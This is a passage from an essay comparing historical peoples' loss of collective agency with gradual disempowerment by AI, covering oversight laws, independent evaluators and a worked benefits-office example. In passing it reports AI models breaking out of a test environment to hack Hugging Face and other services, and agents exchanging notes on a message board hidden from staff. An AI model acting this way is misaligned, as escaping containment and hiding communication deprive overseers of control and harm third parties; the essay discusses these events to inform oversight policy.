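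Finally, whether a society appears to have kept its collective agency can depend on when one looks. In 1843 Hawaiʻi seemed to have secured its independence. By 1911 Japan had regained all its lost powers, but in 1945 it was under foreign occupation. Many Europeans around 1900 expected Māori to die out, but by the 2020s people of Māori descent held more than a quarter of the seats in New Zealand's parliament. It may take generations to find out whether a loss of collective agency is permanent, and both Māori and the Crow are still trying to recover what they lost.

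## Gradual disempowerment by AI and the limits of the comparison

Rulers and conquerors in these cases usually needed the people they governed. Spaniards in Mexico relied on Nahua labour, and the Meiji government depended largely on taxes from farmers. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, examines what would happen if AI removed that need. In its scenario, people and organisations hand over more and more work and decisions to AI because it performs better or costs less, until people can no longer influence what happens to them. This requires neither an invasion nor an AI system that plans a takeover.

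### Why societies serve their members

Kulveit and his co-authors begin by observing that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want. This happens partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work, belief and consent. The second cause is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

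In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for work has stayed at about 60 per cent for over a century. The economy therefore consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to different ones. If AI can do nearly all intellectual work, workers may have few other tasks to move to. A firm that required human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make replacing them even more attractive.

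Culture has a similar safeguard. A movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such a movement going without healthy human followers.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would be in much the same position.

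The last step explains why one system might not make up for failures in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state replaces the lost wages with regular payments. People can still buy food, but the government no longer needs their taxes, and it can threaten to stop the payments. The payments compensate for people's loss of economic power but make them more dependent on politics just as their political power is weakening. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising for more automation.

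*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen inside a single institution. Managers treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Their staff then get less practice and have less standing to object, so bypassing them seems even more sensible the next time. In the end, people still vote and hold office but cannot effectively challenge AI's decisions. The sequence is plausible for skills that fade without use, but it isn't inevitable. Airlines maintain pilots' skills by making them practise emergencies in simulators, even though autopilots do much of the routine flying.

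People can also hand over decisions without losing control of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Whether they can still make those changes matters more than how many decisions AI makes.

### Richer but less influential

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but steadily lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of an economy worth 100. The economy grows to 1,000, and the part they direct doubles to 180. They are twice as rich but direct only 18 per cent of the total. If AI companies then bid up the prices of land, energy and food until they triple, people can buy a third less of them than at the start.

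Wages might give little warning. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a simplified model in which wages rise while AI automates the first tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task.

Kulveit and his co-authors cite Indigenous cultures in North America as an example of relative cultural disempowerment. They describe these cultures as in some ways "more vibrant and expressive than ever", with more elaborate traditional art, wider sharing of knowledge through digital media and stronger ties between tribes. Yet they have little influence within modern states. Human culture might similarly flourish while AI produced most of what people read and watched.

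The comparison does show that a people can express itself freely and still have little power. But it leaves out how these cultures became marginal. Governments took land, banned ceremonies and kept children from learning from their families, and much of the present flourishing followed the end of those policies. These cultures suffered severe losses and partly recovered, whereas "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a loss of influence amid growing abundance. "More vibrant than ever" is also too optimistic a description of their languages. On most of the American reservations that Frye and Parker studied, the share of people speaking an Indigenous language at home has fallen since 1990.

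### Where the contact cases resemble AI

AI most resembles the earlier cases in how people adopt it. A company that refuses to use AI may lose customers to one that does, much as a Māori clan without muskets was vulnerable to neighbours that had them. Adoption can also become harder to reverse. Skolt herders stopped training draught reindeer once they had snowmobiles, and a law firm that uses AI instead of training junior lawyers may have no senior ones in twenty years.

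One group's loss of influence can benefit another. On Cape York, steel axes weakened older men partly because women no longer had to ask them for a tool. Similarly, a tenant who gets sound legal advice from a chatbot depends less on lawyers and has probably gained more control than she has lost.

The loss of leverage also has historical precedents. Crow families who depended on rations had to deal with agents who could withhold them. This is very close to what Kulveit and his co-authors fear from state payments. The residents of Edward River lost their leverage over the mission superintendent when imported food replaced what they caught, though no one intended this.

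It is less certain that familiar roles would stop making sense, as Lear thinks they did for the Crow. None of the peoples in these cases clearly kept its government and land while its way of life became unintelligible. But there was also no case in which a people stopped being needed and lost nothing else. The samurai come closest, and many of them rebelled after the Meiji state gave them bonds in place of their old role. Money evidently did not make up for losing their place in society, although the bonds were also worth less to many of them than the old stipends.

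### Where the comparison breaks down

Some of the societies affected by AI also build it, which should make it easier for them to control. The Crow had no say over tanneries in England and Germany, but American voters can elect people to regulate American AI companies. The many countries that import their AI have less of this advantage. Even in the countries that build it, workers and investors whose income depends on AI may defend its expansion, much as sugar planters living in the Hawaiian kingdom defended their industry.

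People can also design and train AI systems, whereas nobody in Mexico could choose what Cortés wanted. This is probably the most hopeful difference. But "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) argues that it isn't enough for each system to do what its operator asks. A company's AI may raise profits and a ministry's AI may cut costs, both as instructed, while together they leave citizens with less influence.

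Labour is a difference that could make the AI case worse. Colonised people could usually offer labour that somebody wanted, and this seems to have affected how newcomers treated them. Spaniards who wanted tribute and labour kept the Nahua towns running. Settlers on the Great Plains and in much of Australia mainly wanted land, and the people living on it fared worse. The pattern may have other causes, including population density, and being useful often meant forced labour. Still, it somewhat supports the claim that people are safer when the powerful need them. If AI could do all the work, humanity might be in the same position as the Crow after the Army stopped needing them as scouts.

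Weaker societies could sometimes turn to an outside power. Tupou I played Germany off against Britain, and Tlaxcala sent delegates to the Spanish king. Māori won settlements after 1975 partly by persuading a mostly Pākehā public. A worldwide loss of influence to AI would leave no unaffected society to appeal to. People might be able to bargain with AI systems that had different goals, but they would need something to offer.

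The speed of change may also differ. Māori had decades to get used to European goods, and even the bison took more than ten years to disappear. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* cautions that "gradual" means slower than a sudden takeover, but could still mean only a few years. In that case, no generation would grow up with one stage of the technology before the next arrived.

### Would anyone lose power except ordinary people?

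A post on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that AI could leave most people with little power but doubts that everyone would lose it. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners receive the income from the systems' work, and governments can tax it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

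This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It offers much less reassurance about collective agency, because a society has already lost that if a few dozen people make its decisions and nobody else can refuse them. Hawaiʻi's land reform similarly protected the chiefs' estates and left commoners with very little.

The same writer thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is wiser and better motivated than people. That may be true of many individual decisions, but Cornell and Kalt's argument about federal officials on reservations applies here too. Whoever decides should have to answer to the people who bear the consequences, so even a wise AI adviser is safer if people can dismiss it.

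The post also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand and fix once it appears, with AI to help. The Skolts' experience gives reason to doubt this, because by the time the effects of snowmobiles were clear, many families had lost the animals they would have needed to go back. The writer also describes how people might fail to respond. Competition would reward those who hand the most over to AI, and they would adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that the distant future doesn't matter. They would then choose AI systems that play down the danger. The writer found this scenario more convincing than expected.

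### Would a loss of influence hurt?

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that most people have almost no influence to lose. An ordinary worker cannot affect the economy or the direction of technology, and a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Most people are reasonably happy anyway, because they care more about family, friends and hobbies than about influence. If human bankers and bureaucrats already run most people's lives, it may make little difference to those people when AI takes over.

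The essay is right about individuals, but it overlooks what they can do together. A single Japanese farmer had no influence on the land tax, but farmers' revolts in the 1870s helped get it cut. Governments and employers have to take account of millions of individually powerless people because they need large numbers of them, and AI might remove that need.

In a January 2025 forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett, later a founder of Mechanize, made another argument by comparing humans to the European aristocracy. Aristocrats lost power as a class during the Industrial Revolution, but most other people gained, and individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy grew. He argued that a relative decline in human power could similarly leave people richer, with plenty of opportunity to trade with AI.

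This shows that losing relative power need not cause poverty. But former aristocrats were protected by laws that their fellow citizens also relied on, and they could take up other work. The contact cases are less encouraging about property. The United States respected most Hawaiian landowners' titles but kept the crown lands, and New Zealand's government confiscated land even from Māori who had not fought. In a 2025 interview with Wilbin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud said that people might keep their property rights in a machine economy, since keeping humans alive would cost little. He thought depending on this while contributing nothing would be frightening, and admitted that this was one of the vaguer parts of his argument.

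*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* argues that the outcome depends mainly on how fiercely AI systems compete. If one system controlled everything, people would get only what it chose to give them. If many systems cooperated, some might support people out of charity or respect for existing property, and even a billionth of the reachable stars would provide for trillions of people. Intense competition, however, would gradually eliminate any spending on people. The essay gives reason to hope that people would be provided for, but not to be confident of it, because nobody can yet say which of these scenarios is most likely.

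### Resistance and delay

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. Kulveit and his co-authors describe feedback that makes the loss of influence worse, but very little that would slow it down. Jedlička lists several processes they neglect:

- **Mobilisation.** People who blame AI for losing their jobs may organise against it, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–1812. Others whose living depends on AI may organise to defend it.
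- **Divergence.** The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, so they are unlikely to adopt AI at the same speed or in the same way.
- **Lock-in.** An early decision can shape a technology for generations. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks.
- **Attachment and resentment.** Some people will become fond of AI companions, while others will react against systems that seem to limit their freedom.

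He also argues that fear of very powerful AI could change politics before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", which could slow or stop AI development.

The historical cases support Jedlička in that people nearly always resisted and the process was seldom smooth. They give less support to his view of the outcome. The Māori King movement and the Hawaiian petitions against annexation were impressive feats of organisation, but neither prevented the loss they opposed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His criticism is therefore a good reason to expect that events could unfold in several ways, but a weaker reason to expect a better outcome.

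In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society at a pace set by people and organisations. For example, AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators change them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published earlier by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the internet. They think institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform.

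If they are right, societies will have more time, which was valuable in most of the contact cases. But people can still lose influence through a slower change, because some of the bottlenecks are also where they exercise control. Kapoor and colleagues want to speed up drug testing, which could greatly benefit patients. Whether people lose influence would depend on how regulators did it. They could automate the paperwork and keep the power to reject a drug, or they could start routinely accepting an AI system's approval.

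### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

The best direct evidence so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

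| Possible harm | Severe example | Severe cases | Signs that harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Distorted values | The user trusts only Claude's moral judgement | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.018% |

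(The last column also includes conversations that the researchers rated as moderate.)

These rates are low, but if a service handled 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would be severe cases of the first kind. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people sent romantic messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. Those who adopted false beliefs mostly kept them.

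Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment positively more often than conversations in general. Ratings were much lower where people had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. Because companies use human preferences to train AI, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. Choosing the answers it scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common.

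The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose, even within the most personal topics. They could not tell why, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings.

Claude models classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who regretted a decision later and never mentioned it to Claude.

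A larger gap is that the study examines whether people think and act for themselves, which is only part of whether a society controls its future. By the study's definition, losing a skill is not disempowering if people can still understand the world and act on their values, so someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. A Skolt herder with a snowmobile might also have had accurate beliefs and acted on his own values, yet he depended on petrol and spare parts at prices he couldn't influence. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that AI's effects on individuals could spread to society. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and AI has distorted the teams' values, their success could spread those values through the economy and culture.

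### Measuring a whole society

Nobody has a comparable measure for a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several, and each would miss something important.

| Possible measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | Who decides how to spend the income |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Managers who approve AI's decisions without being able to judge them |
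| Share of popular content that people mainly create | People who write to suit an AI recommendation system |
| Complexity of new laws | Laws that became complex for other reasons, or that AI makes easier to understand |

The figures already available are no better. About 40 per cent of the Claude conversations in the December 2025 sample concerned software development, but this does not show how much of the resulting code AI wrote or who chose what to build. "Gradual Disempowerment" cites a 2024 experiment in which readers could not tell AI-written poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more highly. This shows that AI can compete with poets, at least for the readers tested, but not how much of the poetry people read is written by AI. The long stability of workers' share of American GDP is mildly reassuring, but it could continue for some time while employees kept their salaries and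 AI made more of their decisions.

People are also still trying to steer AI. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counted 142 American copyright cases over generative AI by September 2026. He represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. According to Jedlička, other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt companies' training data. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded while studios still needed them, much as Tlaxcala used its position to obtain privileges from Spain. But such contracts last only a few years, so writers will have to keep enough leverage to renew the limits.

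The number of protests or lawsuits is a better measure of people's effort than of their influence. Days before Butterick wrote, the US government filed a statement in one of the copyright cases supporting the AI companies' position that training on copyrighted works is fair use.

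## What the cases suggest for human oversight of AI

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let people understand, correct and stop AI systems and decide where to use them. In the historical cases, societies tended to keep more control when they had time, a body that could act for them, their own knowledge of the newcomers, some say over what came in, and resources that nobody could sell piece by piece. Each of these conditions has a rough counterpart in AI policy.

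The cases support some lessons for AI better than others. A lesson is strong if several cases support it with few exceptions and the reason behind it should also apply to AI. It is weak if the exceptions are important or the evidence is thin, and speculative if no case really tests it.

### Time

Skolt herders and the residents of Edward River found it hard to recover their independence once they relied on outside supplies. These cases strongly suggest that oversight should be working before a society depends on AI, because adding it later means threatening something people need.

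AI development is meanwhile speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal data from Anthropic and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and thought much of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Progress on messier work may also be slower.

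Even the lower figure matters for laws that follow a fixed schedule. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, about 14 months after METR's report. In that time, Anthropic would make 28 months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, or about 20 months' worth at 1.4 times.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has shown that a leading company can interrupt its own work. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time the company paused development over safety. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a second pause ran from 20 September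 to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI used the pauses to isolate its tests better and monitor its models more closely. But the company alone decided when each pause began and ended, and its rivals could carry on. The inference that slower progress alone would protect human control is weak, because Hawaiʻi's chiefs had plenty of time and their kingdom still fell.

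### A body with authority

No Māori clan could safely refuse muskets on its own, and Skolt households could not protect herding by each making a sensible purchase. These cases strongly suggest that when every AI developer loses ground by holding back, someone needs the authority to bind them all. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, while METR was measuring how much Anthropic had sped up.

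Four laws give public bodies some authority over AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the American laws.

| Law | In effect from | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers |
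| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rule on human oversight | December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, after a postponement | Makers of high-risk systems must let people override and stop them, and organisations using them must assign trained staff with the authority to do so |

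The American laws mainly require developers to provide information. None of the duties in the table requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and a far smaller share for the largest.

The EU rule goes further in regulating how people use AI, but it applies only to listed uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and does not cover training a new model. Other parts of the Act let the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model that poses serious risks.

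Laws have already shaped companies' written policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the definitions in California's law and the EU Act. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, unreleased models that might evade oversight. Those unreleased models deserve more attention than the wording suggests, because the models that hacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and a regulator that oversees models only after release would have been too late.

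### Independent knowledge

Japan trained its own translators, while the Māori chiefs at Waitangi relied on a translation by an outsider. These cases suggest that people overseeing AI need knowledge that developers have not selected for them. The inference is weak, because Hawaiʻi had high literacy and still lost its independence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October 2026 that METR staff would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six of them now have Anthropic equipment, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

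METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because publishing such details could speed up the AI race, but the redactions leave readers to take some of METR's conclusions on trust.

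METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but contradicted the company by finding it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Outsiders would have struggled to reach that judgement from public information.

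OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces narrower agreements with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce has six weeks on site to study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo has six people on site for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors.

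Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Apollo soon used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them.

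Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators employee-level access. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but credits the company for choosing good evaluators when it was not forced to have any.

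The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that official testers find newer models harder to oversee.

Oversight lacks a right of access that a company cannot narrow or withdraw. Redaction would also matter less if a public body could see the full evidence in confidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the complete report. Legislators could then check METR's reasoning without handing it to the company's competitors.

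### Control of entry

Developers currently decide when to put a new model into use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

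OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. Even with a good one, a company would be judging its own argument unless someone outside could reject it.

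American voters refused more publicly on 3 November 2026, when they voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution.

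In these votes, as in Amish decisions, the people who would live with the result made a binding choice together. But the voters refused a building, and AI will still reach them through employers, schools and phones. A company can also build elsewhere. The Crow and many Māori clans suffered from decisions that other people made far away, which strongly suggests that a town can't control AI through its own planning rules alone.

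The votes may be more useful as leverage, because developers currently need land, electricity and permits. A league of towns might trade permission to build for cheaper power, a share of revenue or a say in how local services use AI, much as Amish leaders bargained with the dairies. This is speculative, because none of the cases shows a community using leverage over a supplier's buildings to influence its product.

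### The power to stop

OpenAI has a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

Somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order to stop. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Forlini also reports that before the July attack, OpenAI's agents had exchanged notes for months on a message board that employees did not know existed. A fast off switch would have made little difference during those months.

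The system also covers only one company's research. It gives no outside authority the right to order a halt, and it can't recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work).

Stopping a system is also harder when society relies on it. Skolt herders were legally free to go back to skis, but in practice they no longer could. The cases strongly suggest that the power to stop an AI system depends on being able to manage without it. Few current laws and company safeguards protect that ability. The EU rule requires a person who can switch a system off, but doesn't require an organisation to keep enough staff to do the work afterwards.

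### A share in the machines

If AI replaces much human work, people will need another source of income, which broader ownership could provide. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed taxing large companies and privately held land at 2.5 per cent of their value each year. Companies would pay in shares, and a national fund would distribute money and shares to every adult citizen. He later suggested giving people a portion of computing power instead. California's SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which is a modest step in that direction.

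The contrast between Tonga and New Zealand suggests the form of ownership will matter. Poor households under pressure might sell their shares one at a time, as Māori owners sold land and Skolt families sold reindeer. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state-owned companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply.

Alaska avoids that problem by paying its residents each year from a fund built on oil revenue and not letting them sell their place in it. But the governor halved the payment in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that it depends on an annual decision by the legislature. A stake that nobody can sell may therefore still depend on a government's goodwill, as Queen Liliʻuokalani found with the crown lands.

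Whether shared ownership would preserve people's influence is speculative, because no historical case involved a people living on income from machines that could run without them. In those cases, people used land or animals through their own work, and the newcomers often needed their labour. Giving citizens votes as well as dividends would help, but only if they could enforce the results of those votes.

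### Three objections

**Formal oversight can be ineffective.** Māori had a treaty that guaranteed their authority, but they still lost most of their land. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) similarly argues that METR, an outside evaluator, has too few staff, is socially too close to AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR's latest reports, published after Gyges wrote, show that it will publish findings its host company may dislike, but they don't resolve the concern about authority.

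Putting a person in charge of each decision isn't enough either. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to detect fraud in unemployment claims. When the state reviewed about 22,000 findings the software had made by itself, 93 per cent were wrong. Among about 31,000 in which staff had played some part, 44 per cent were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but staff failed to catch many errors.

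The best way to judge oversight is by what it has stopped or changed, and by who can take it away. An audit that has never led to a correction deserves suspicion. But even neglected rights can become useful later. The Treaty of Waitangi gave Māori little protection in the 1860s, yet since 1975 it has been the basis for apologies, settlements and new institutions. This is a reason to put rights in writing, though people may wait a long time for them to be honoured.

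**A country that holds back may give another the advantage.** Māori clans that declined to arm faced this danger. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI sees the same danger for a company that holds back alone, so it wants developers to agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. The proposal does not set the thresholds.

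The strength of this objection depends on how much each measure would slow AI development. OpenAI expected its August safeguards to add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training. A company whose computing power quadrupled every year would add that much in about seven weeks. Outside evaluators and incident reports should cause less delay. Countries can probably adopt such measures without an agreement. The objection is stronger against a halt of several years, unless the main rivals stop too. The history of nuclear agreements suggests that they are more likely to do so if each of them expects to benefit.

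Keeping people in charge of public services raises this problem much less, because a city that retains some caseworkers pays more for its benefits office but doesn't expose itself to invasion.

**An authority strong enough to control AI could also control citizens.** Meiji Japan used force to suppress farmers who opposed its reforms, and Hawaiʻi's unified government was easy for a small armed group to seize. An agency able to inspect every large computer and switch off any AI system would be similarly dangerous if its leaders abused that power or a small group seized it.

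If such decisions are left to companies, however, a few executives make them, not citizens. Dividing the powers would be safer. An inspector could order a short halt, a court could decide whether to extend it, and a legislature could set the rules, without any of them running the AI systems. Tlaxcala's rotating governorship and the Amish practice of asking members to reaffirm the rules support this only weakly, since both involve small communities and neither had to control a technology that could decide a war.

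### A city benefits office

Suppose a city is considering letting AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, run its benefits office. Its fifty caseworkers each decide 40 applications a week, 2,000 in all. The agents could do the same work at once, and the supplier says the city would need only ten people.

Even if the council reserved the right to cancel the contract at any time, that right would soon be of little use. Ten caseworkers can decide 400 applications a week, so if the agents began making serious mistakes and the city switched them off, the backlog would grow by 1,600 a week. Recruiting and training replacements might take six months, by which time more than 40,000 applications would be waiting. Most mayors would therefore leave the agents running and hope they could be fixed.

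Suppose half the applications are renewals. The city could pass a rule extending existing benefits automatically in an emergency. That would leave 1,000 new applications a week, which 25 caseworkers could handle. To stay able to reverse its decision, the city would have to pay 15 more people than the supplier recommends, but it would still save half its original wage bill.

To keep the decision reversible, the city needs several powers:

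| Power | How the city keeps it |
|---|---|
| Setting the rules | The council decides who qualifies, and the agents only apply its criteria |
| Approving changes | The supplier can't install a new version until the city has tested it on old cases |
| Checking | Caseworkers decide 100 random applications a week without seeing the agents' answers |
| Overruling | A claimant can appeal to a person who can order payment |
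| Stopping | City staff can switch off the agents without the supplier's help |
| Managing without the agents | The city keeps 25 trained caseworkers and holds its own records |
| Ending the arrangement | Permission expires after two years unless the council votes to renew it |

The weekly check would cover 1,300 applications every three months. If the agents wrongly refused 2 per cent, staff would expect to find about 26 errors and would readily notice a doubling to 52. The check would be much worse at protecting small groups. If 1 per cent of applicants spoke a particular language, only about 13 of them would appear in the sample, and even a large rise in their error rate could go unnoticed. The city would need to deliberately check more of their cases. It would also have to investigate disagreements between caseworkers and the agents, since caseworkers make mistakes too.

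The expiry date matters because it means the contract ends if nobody acts. A contract that renewed automatically would weaken the council, much as the government's right to reuse an old budget weakened Japan's parliament.

Caseworkers also need practice working without the agents, so the city could run the office without agents for one week a year. If the office can't cope, the council will know that it can't use its formal power to stop the agents in practice.

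People who rely on benefits have the most to lose and the least ability to go elsewhere, much like Crow families who depended on rations. Their representatives should help decide whether the trial begins and see the results of the weekly checks. Otherwise the people the city serves could have no power, even if the city kept all of its own.

The EU's rule on human oversight will support several of these demands once it applies to benefits decisions. The three American state laws concern developers, so an American city would have to write most of the powers into its contract. A small city may have too little leverage to get them alone, and could do better by buying jointly with other cities before any of them depends on the supplier. It could also start with renewals, which are simpler, and have its staff handle new applications for the first two years.

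If the supplier refuses these terms, the council can still wait. If the savings depend on losing nearly all the caseworkers, the council should assume that future councils won't be able to reverse the decision.
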